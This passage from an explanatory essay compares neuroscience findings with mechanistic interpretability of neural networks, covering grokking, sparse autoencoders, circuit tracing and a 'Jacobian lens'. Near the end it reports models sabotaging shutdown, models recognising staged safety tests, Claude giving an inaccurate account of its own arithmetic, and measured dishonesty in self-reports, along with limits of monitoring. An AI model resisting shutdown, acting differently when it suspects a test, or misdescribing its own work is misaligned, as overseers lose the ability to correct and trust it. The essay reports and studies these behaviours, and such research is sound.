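| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Twenty-four conditions can be sorted into two groups in 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, ways. If the neurons mix their inputs thoroughly enough, a later neuron can learn any of these sortings. Rigotti and colleagues found that the recorded activity came close to this ideal when the monkeys were right and fell well short of it when they made mistakes. The researchers also altered the recordings so that no neuron, on average, fired more in one task than in the other, and they could still tell from the neurons together which task the monkey was doing.

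This counts against trying to understand the prefrontal cortex one neuron at a time. A few weighted sums can't summarise the neurons' activity either, since activity that allows so many sortings must spread over many dimensions. A short description of another kind is still possible, because even a two-dimensional surface can curve through many dimensions. Rigotti and colleagues offer a short explanation, at Marr's computational level, of why the neurons mix information. They can also predict from the activity when a monkey is likely to make a mistake, but they don't have a mechanism.

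Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, are more hopeful about single neurons. They argue that because firing rates can't be negative and firing uses energy, there is pressure on the brain to represent unrelated quantities in separate neurons. We can check this with two quantities that vary evenly and independently between 0 and 1. If we measure energy by the square of the firing rate, two neurons that each represent an equal mixture of both quantities use 75 per cent more energy than two neurons that represent one each, for the same range of signals.

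Whittington and Dorrell cite prefrontal neurons that track surprisingly abstract things, such as progress through a task. So the prefrontal cortex may contain both neurons that track one thing and neurons that mix several, with mixing where a task depends on combinations. But they admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated".

### One rhythm from many settings

About 30 neurons control the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, and biologists have known for decades how they connect. In one of their rhythms, three groups of neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder built a model with one neuron for each group (*Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, 2004). They tried more than 20 million combinations of neuron properties and synaptic strengths. About a fifth produced the three-part rhythm, and more than 450,000 matched the timing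 in real lobsters. A synapse that was strong in one of these matching models could be weak in another.

These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to understand a circuit by averaging measurements from many animals. Suppose a circuit produces the right rhythm whenever two strengths multiply to 4. One animal could have strengths of 1 and 4, and another 4 and 1. The averages are 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so a circuit with the average strengths would not produce the right rhythm, even though both animals' circuits do.

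In 2006 Schulz, Goaillard and Marder reported that real crabs also vary, with some electrical currents in the same identified neuron differing two- to fourfold between animals. But the neurons still fire in the same order, which is enough to predict how the stomach will move. The model is therefore evidence that no single set of numbers is correct for the circuit, but that its rhythm can be described cleanly.

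That description doesn't fully hold under extreme conditions. In a 2012 study, Tang and colleagues warmed crabs' stomach circuits. The circuits kept their rhythm over a wide range of temperatures, but when they became too hot, they lost it in ways that differed from crab to crab. So although researchers can explain the general mechanism and even build it, they would have to measure a particular crab to answer some what-if questions about it.

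### Decisions all over the brain

Most laboratories record from a few brain regions that they expect to matter. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscientists, recorded from almost the whole mouse brain. Its paper, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), covers 279 regions in 139 mice. Twelve laboratories trained the mice on the same task and inserted probes 699 times, detecting signals from about 620,000 neurons. About 75,000 of these passed the strictest checks that a signal came from only one neuron. In the task, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre for a reward.

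Signals about the patch appeared briefly in the regions known for vision and then spread to parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, where activity also reflected the mouse's choice. Signals about the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to the reward were widespread too. Dividing a mouse's brain into separate regions for seeing, deciding and moving the paws is therefore only roughly accurate.

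A signal in a brain region doesn't show that the mouse uses it there. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (*Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision*, 2021) trained mice on a similar task with a wheel and also found signals about movement all over the upper surface of the cortex. But when they silenced small patches of it with light, the mice's choices shifted only if the patch was in the visual areas or one frontal area. So, at least in the cortex, fewer areas may cause a decision than carry signals about it. Researchers can use the brain-wide recordings to predict choices from activity in many places, but not to work out the steps by which a mouse decides.

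### What a wiring diagram gives

A complete map of the connections between neurons might show which signals lead where. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and Anthony Movshon debated the value of such maps in 2012, and Seung argued that they could reveal how brains compute. But Jeff Lichtman of Harvard, who makes these maps, told Nautilus that nobody will suddenly understand the brain, any more than anyone understands New York City. He would settle for describing the brain, though he thinks no one can relate neurons to behaviour without knowing how they are connected.

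Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* for longer than of any other animal. John White and colleagues mapped its 302 neurons in 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested 23,433 pairs of neurons and found evidence that signals often leave the mapped routes. Some responses depended on small proteins called neuropeptides, and disappeared in mutant worms that could not release them normally. The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on the wiring did. After nearly forty years, the map was still useful for identifying neurons and possible routes between them, but it was a poor substitute for measuring the signals.

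The fly's wiring has been more informative. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a map of a whole adult fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. Like other such maps, it doesn't record how strong the synapses are. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault adds in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that it doesn't show how fast they act.

Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole brain in 2024 by simply guessing most of what was missing. They gave every neuron the same properties and set each connection by the formula

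strength of the connection from j to i = c × Aᵢⱼ.

Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if the synapses are inhibitory. The researchers found the constant c by trial and error and used the same value for the whole brain. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs in order to start feeding. This is impressive for such a crude model, and it suggests that some of the fly's short routes from sensation to action depend mostly on which neurons connect and how many synapses they share.

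Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and trained the unknown connection strengths until the network could detect motion. The network's activity then matched recordings from real flies across dozens of experiments, although they had not trained it on any recordings. A wiring map seems to be most useful to someone who already knows what the circuit is for.

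The largest map of this kind in a mammal covers a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the MICrONS Consortium (2025) recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Ding and colleagues compared the map with the recordings and found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close together they are. This rule is short and people can check it, but it describes how the tissue tends to be organised. Nobody can yet follow the steps by which the tissue recognises what the mouse is looking at. The map also lacks most of the tissue's inputs and outputs, which start or end elsewhere in the brain.

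### Flies and worms inside computers

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, paused to clean itself and began to eat, while dots representing its brain flickered beside it. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* quotes Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, as writing "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross credits the fly's behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. An emulation is supposed to reproduce the causal steps inside a brain closely enough to behave as the brain would, even in new situations.

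Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest than the video, which came out a few days earlier. The program goes through four steps every 15 milliseconds.

1. If the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the program activates matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model of the brain.
2. The model calculates which other neurons respond.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry signals from brain to body, and turns their activity into commands such as "go forward" or "groom".
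4. Ready-made controllers, which had learned to imitate real flies, move the legs, and this changes what the fly senses next.

A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry such commands, and about 15,000 more in its nerve cord that turn the commands into movements. The program has no nerve cord. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly some of the brain's signals affect the body, and they acknowledge that activity in the visual system has little influence on what the simulated fly does.

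*Preserving Hope* points out that a script with three rules could replace the brain model: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same. *Preserving Hope* also asks whether the compass bump appeared in the model as the fly turned. Checking this would be a good test because it would compare a step inside the model with one measured in real flies. Eon's account doesn't report any such comparison.

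Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made the same point in *The digital sphinx* by connecting the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to the body of a virtual fly. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs, so that the body would move like a real fly. The resulting creature walked very realistically.

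All the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues say that random wiring could have worked as well as the worm's. They don't report testing this, though doing so would have made the demonstration stronger. One of the journal's reviewers took *The digital sphinx* to be mainly a reply to Eon. Researchers at Janelia had already built a virtual fly without using any animal's wiring. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes how they trained an artificial network on the movements of real flies, which enabled the virtual fly to walk and fly convincingly.

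The release of the male fly's connectome in 2026 led to more demonstrations, including one in which a fly brain plays *Beat Saber*, a game of slicing blocks in time to music. Its creator said that he had overtrained it on one song and that it fails on others. Mineault adds that the fly brain makes little use of what it sees. He still welcomes the new map because it includes the nerve cord. A simulation could now, in principle, use the fly's own circuits to move a virtual body, though he considers this an unsolved research problem.

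These systems match some of an animal's outward behaviour, but none is a working copy of the animal. Two sorting programs can likewise produce the same results through different steps. The brain model inside Eon's fly is better tested than the demonstration built around it, because Shiu and colleagues had compared the model's predictions with what particular neurons do in real flies.

### What the successes have in common

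Whittington and Dorrell note that many of the successes concern simple algorithms that people can define exactly. To keep track of its heading, a fly only has to add up its turns, which gives a single number. A grid module represents two numbers, and the lobster's stomach circuit repeats a cycle. In each case researchers could work out what the circuit had to do before they looked inside. They can't do this for vision or language, where nobody can say exactly what the brain computes.

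The fly's compass also depends on very little learned information. Mineault notes that flies' brains are much alike and that their wiring explains much of what they do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A fly learns which view goes with which position of the bump, and experimenters have retrained this link so that a turning scene moved the bump backwards. But the ring works in the same way whatever the fly has seen. This makes it a poor test of the incompressibility argument, which holds that no one could briefly describe a system that knows 30,000 kinds of object.

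Simon's worry that people mainly notice the systems they can understand applies here too. Neuroscientists have studied the fly's compass and grid cells closely partly because the early recordings looked orderly, so these cases don't show how much of a brain can be described simply.

Some of the successes involve learned rather than innate structure, though. Whittington and Dorrell cite prefrontal cortex in animals that have learned to remember sequences. The activity there seems to have a separate slot for each place in the sequence, and each slot can hold different items. The best case against labelling neurons came from the same region, in Rigotti and colleagues' monkeys, which performed much the same kind of task. A description in terms of slots may therefore be clean even where many single neurons have mixed responses, just as three overlapping directions can be clean when no unit stands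 for one feature.

The slots still depend on a task with a simple structure, which suggests that a task's structure matters more than whether an animal has to learn it. If a task has only one good solution, anything that performs it well should arrive at a similar one. Whittington and Dorrell report that artificial networks trained to keep track of their position learn the same kind of attractor that researchers found in the fly and in the entorhinal cortex, though nobody designed it into them.

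## What has been found in artificial neural networks

One of the most complete explanations of a trained network covers an exact task, modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because the hours start again after 12. This is addition modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 113 and then worked out how the networks did it.

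### A network that adds by turning

The main network was a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, but it had only one layer. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it quite suddenly began to get the rest right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

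Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds by rotation. A smaller example of the method is adding 4 and 5 modulo 7, which gives 2.

1. Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly round a circle, 51.4° apart, and represent each by the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97).
2. Combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

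sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The result is (−0.22, 0.97), the position of 2 on the circle. The two angles add up to more than a full turn, so the numbers wrap around to 0 after 6 without any extra step.

3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its place and this point.

| Possible answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 |

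With 113 numbers on the circle, a single calculation would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network widens this narrow margin by doing the calculation five times, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large, and adding the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and its neighbours get about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights, the activations and the output. The weights that turn the last units' activations into scores consist of waves at the five frequencies, apart from a remainder of under 0.55 per cent. A formula built from those waves accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Much of what the formula leaves out is probably noise, because the loss fell to about a fifth of its original value when the researchers used the formula's scores in place of the network's own. When they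 removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, whereas its performance improved slightly when they removed the others.

The explanation also accounted for the sudden success. The researchers tracked both the rotation method and memorisation during training by measuring how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, or with everything except them. This revealed changes that could not be seen from the network's answers alone. The rotation method had been growing steadily while the network still failed, and the jump came when training, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers that were interfering with it.

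Similar networks can use a different method. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named the rotation method the "clock" and found an alternative, which they called the "pizza". The pizza method averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average of 4 and 5 lies in the direction of 4.5 steps round the circle, and doubling that angle gives nine steps, which is again the position of 2. But if two points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre, where the direction is hard to read. The signal is therefore about four times weaker for 0 and 3 than for 4 and 5, and this difference reveals that a network is using the pizza method. A single network can use both methods at once.

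Whether all these networks use the same mechanism depends on how much detail we include. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can change the circuits a network learns, and that different designs use very different numbers of frequencies. It still argues that they all carry out one abstract algorithm, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers until only one answer fits every frequency. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator that does the sums with pictures also represents them as waves and uses the same identities to combine the waves.

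In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) verified the whole algorithm a small transformer uses for ordinary multi-digit addition. They included rare, difficult cases such as 44,445 + 55,555, where a carry has to pass through every digit. As with the fly's compass, researchers knew exactly what the network had to compute, and could draw on centuries of mathematics to guess how. The wave method is specific to modular addition, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out, and would not help explain how a network understands a joke.

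### Pulling features apart

Many single units in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). The usual explanation is superposition, which let two units store the three features A, B and C in the earlier example. Large networks have far more room for superposition. A space of 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but the number that are nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

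Researchers try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations x as a sum of a few features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction and each f, which can't be negative, is the strength of that feature. There are usually many more features than units. In the simplest version, training makes the following total as small as possible:

(size of the error)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

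The number λ sets the penalty for using features. Without a penalty, many different sums would fit the activations equally well. The directions of A, B and C in the small example add up to zero, so the activations (1, 0) could mean A alone or 2A + B + C. The penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, which favours A alone. If A and B are both present, the exact sum with the smallest penalty is A + B, with both at full strength, whereas the simple reading in the earlier example gave each at half strength. If all three are present, the activations are zero, just as if none were, and no method can recover them. The approach depends on most features being absent most of the time.

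In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this method to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers increased the feature's activity, the model began to claim that it was the bridge, which showed that the feature affected the model's behavior.

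However, the rewriting loses a good deal of information. In the same year, OpenAI's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced some of those activations with the rewritten ones, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features also vary with the autoencoder's random starting values.

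### Tracing a calculation

A list of features doesn't explain how one leads to another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces some of these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the four-step method.

1. Train a substitute, with 30 million features, for the parts of the model that process each word separately. A feature can affect several later layers directly. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that a substitute built layer by layer would tend to list the same feature again at each one.
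2. Run the substitute on a single prompt. Add a correction for whatever it gets wrong, and copy from the original model which earlier words it attends to at each point.
3. Draw a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others. Remove the unimportant ones and group similar ones by hand.
4. Test the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

When Claude completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

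For 36 + 59, the graph had two paths. On one, the model estimated that the sum was near 92. On the other, it used only the last digits, and a feature for "6 plus 9" led to "ends in 5". Together, these two results are enough to find the sum. Only one of the ten numbers from 88 to 97, for example, ends in 5, and that is the correct answer, 95.

When asked how it had got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums in a separate way. The shoppers who praised identical stockings made much the same mistake when they gave a reason that anybody might give.

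The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in text that contained no written sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. The model correctly predicted that the volume came out in 1995 by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998. The feature therefore does the same addition in different contexts, much as part of a database engine performs the same operation on different data.

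Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even then, they say, it captures only a small fraction of what the model is doing, and the examples they publish are the successes. The method can't explain why the model attends to one word rather than another, which is sometimes a crucial step. Some swaps worked only when the researchers made the new features several times stronger than their natural level. Their most consistent finding was "massive complexity" even in simple cases.

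The figure of a quarter is the researchers' informal judgement about one tool and the prompts they chose. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the model is understandable, and a better tool might raise the figure. Others can check the method, since Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

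### Training a network to be readable

Ordinary training doesn't reward legibility, but researchers can change the training. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They kept nearly all of a network's weights at zero while it learned to predict computer code, so that each unit had only a few connections. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then removed every unit that a particular task did not need. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that performed equally well.

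One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. An early unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. Another circuit works out how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long text would dilute this average, and the network made the mistakes they expected. Predicting a new failure from a mechanism is a demanding test, and few explanations of language models have passed one like it.

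These networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, partly because today's chips are designed for full tables of weights. At a given size, sparser networks had simpler circuits but made worse predictions. Larger networks improved the trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and large language models have many billions. So at least some of the tangle in ordinary networks is avoidable, but nobody yet knows how to avoid it at a useful scale.

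### A workspace for words

In July 2026 another group at Anthropic reported that large models may already keep part of their processing in a readable form. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that a model was ready to put into words. They measured how a small change in the activations h at one layer affects the final activations at the same word and later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

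J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

The Jacobian lens uses a Jacobian matrix to find, for each word in a language model's vocabulary, the direction in the model's activations that generally makes it more likely to output that word, now or later. The method turns the activations at any point into a ranked list of words.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the list at the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated step like this, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time.

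At most points in the middle layers, about 25 of these word directions are active. They never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, but they affect the model's answers far more than that share suggests. In a further test with 90 prompts, the researchers used another method to find the direction for the hidden concept, then split it into a part made of word directions and a much larger remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the swap from altering the word directions.

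Many processes seem to use these directions. After a swap from "France" to "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. But of 192 such swaps, only 76 worked at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Swaps of number words did especially badly.

Other processes bypass the word directions. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its word direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When they suppressed the strongest word directions, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed nearly all questions with a hidden step.

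Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the global workspace theory of consciousness, according to which many specialised processes in the brain work separately and a small shared store makes selected results available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory, commented on the work at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and their questions led to some changes in the study while it was under way. The likeness is incomplete because signals in the brain loop back and forth to sustain the workspace, while in a transformer they pass through the layers once for each word. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an openly available model, concludes that the result doesn't settle that question.

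The lens is the closest thing so far to Chalmers' log of thoughts, but it produces only a list of words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, which is the problem Chalmers raised about lists of features. The basic lens also misses concepts that have no one-word name, and some of its lists make no sense. It is also weak as an abstraction, because the researchers generally can't predict whether a new task will use the workspace or bypass it.

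### Many small rules

Both Anthropic studies found general concepts in Claude, but Lindsey and colleagues also found several mechanisms, some of them crude, at work on almost every prompt. If a model's ability comes mostly from a huge number of narrow rules, a full account of it will be long, as Lillicrap and Kording would expect.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) offers some evidence for this from several language models doing sums. It found units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and make the matching answers more likely. No single unit is reliable, but together they usually produce the right answer, and the paper calls this a "bag of heuristics". In the same year, another group re-examined a network trained on the board game Othello and found that it tracks the pieces partly through many local rules, each covering a particular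 arrangement of squares. A network can therefore represent the board clearly while computing that representation through many separate rules.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) reached a different conclusion about similar models. They found that these models represent numbers along a spiral, which repeats every 10 and every 100 among other intervals, and add them much as the clock method does. The two accounts may partly describe the same units. A unit that follows a wave repeating every ten numbers also responds to a particular last digit, so it can look like a rule of thumb when examined alone and like part of a calculation when examined with the others. Neither account explains everything the models do with numbers, and most of what a language model does is less orderly than arithmetic.

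### Do different systems learn the same things?

Different networks may learn the same features and circuits, an idea Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call the universality hypothesis. If they do, explaining one network will help explain others. The hypothesis resembles the convergence claim in Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar within a single model. Claude uses many of the same features for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and it shares more features across languages than a smaller model does.

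In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared networks trained on pictures with networks trained on text. For each picture and its caption, they checked whether the two networks agreed on which other items were most similar. The agreement rose as the language models got better. They suggest that networks are converging on a shared model of reality because the networks all learn from the same world. But the best scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

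Such scores are also easy to inflate. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment, makes a table for each network of how similarly it responds to every pair of pictures, and then compares the tables. Suppose that two networks have nothing in common and all their activations are random. With d units in each network and n pictures, the usual version of the measure gives a score of roughly

d / (d + n).

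The similarity score is 0.91 for networks with 1,000 units compared on 100 pictures, which is close to a perfect match, but only 0.09 for networks with ten units. The larger networks look far more alike even though neither pair shares anything.

Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that width and depth both inflate the similarity scores of real networks. Deeper networks, for instance, have more pairs of layers to compare, so a good match is more likely to turn up by chance. After they corrected for chance, most of the convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text still tended to place the same items close together. This is a weaker kind of similarity, but it suggests that the networks have learned some of the same categories.

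Comparisons with brains have a similar problem when they rely on fitting a network's activations to brain recordings, as Binz and colleagues did with Centaur. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined how well language models predict three well-known sets of recordings from people reading or listening. In one set, each sentence's length and position in the passage, together with the meanings of single words, explained most of the models' success. In earlier studies, researchers had also tested their models on moments right next to those used for fitting. Because brain activity changes slowly, a trivial measure of closeness in time predicted that activity better than the language models did. The networks that learned to keep track of position are stronger evidence because researchers compared a specific mechanism, the attractor, and not just a prediction score.

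Networks can converge on similar representations even if each relies on many narrow rules. Two networks may both represent cats as similar to dogs and very different from lorries, yet recognise a cat by quite different collections of rules. Shared concepts would help people to read what a network represents, but they might still have to learn a long list of rules before they could explain how the network produced that representation.

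### Full explanation or useful tools

In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott called the search for full mechanistic explanations misguided. Besides making the argument from incompressibility, they wrote in AI Frontiers that a decade of work on one promising method after another had produced few tools that anyone relied on. They cited a 2023 study in which researchers at Google DeepMind spent months examining how a model with 70 billion weights chooses the letter of an answer in a multiple-choice test. The researchers' explanation held only partly when they changed the labels on the answers. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, finding patterns across the whole network that correlate with something like honesty and then monitoring or adjusting them.

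Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to share some of these doubts. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had helped to work out how a network does modular addition. In March 2025 the team reported that a simple probe trained on a model's raw activations detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, especially kinds of request that were not in the training data. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced a move away from complete reverse-engineering. The team planned to choose problems that matter for safety, try the simplest method first and measure progress on tasks with a clear result.

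In an earlier example, researchers elsewhere had reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Members of the team read the written reasoning of one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and suspected that it was confused about which of its instructions came first. Without studying the model's circuits, they tested this by telling it plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the sabotage stopped.

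Gao replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defending the original aim and citing his team's sparse networks as progress. He compares a network to a program with a bug. A programmer who finds the cause can be fairly confident in the fix, while one who tries changes until the bug disappears may only have hidden it. This is a good reason to want mechanisms, but it doesn't show that anyone can find them in large models with an acceptable amount of effort.

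Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also has an ambitious goal for interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compared it to a brain scan for AI and wrote that Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. He argued that behaviour alone might not reveal whether a powerful model was deceiving people. His goal is closer to diagnosing faults than to explaining a model completely, so the argument from incompressibility counts less against it than against the goal of writing down everything a model has learned.

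The two approaches had moved closer together by 2026. The Jacobian lens came from an ambitious laboratory, but it takes little compute and people can use it without a full theory of the model. In safety tests, it sometimes showed words such as "fake" when a model had recognised that the situation was staged. Suppressing those words could bring out bad behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

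Gurnee and colleagues also used the idea to change a model. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about its ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask about them. Its reports on its own work then became more honest, even without such interruptions. In one test, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is the most dishonest. The score rose to 0.22 when the researchers suppressed the ethical words that training had added to the workspace. They had found a cause of the model's honesty that they could control, though they don't know how words enter the workspace.

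Keller and Eisenmann (2026) judge in *Understanding Large Language Models* that current methods don't come close to explaining everything that language models do.

Detection is a more modest aim, but Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their method would very likely miss important steps, so finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model was safe. Gurnee and colleagues were similarly cautious in July 2026, less than eighteen months before Amodei's target. They expect the lens to be useful for monitoring but don't claim that every sophisticated plan must appear in it. If training reinforced a harmful habit often enough, the habit might become automatic and, like continuing a passage in Spanish, might not pass through the workspace.
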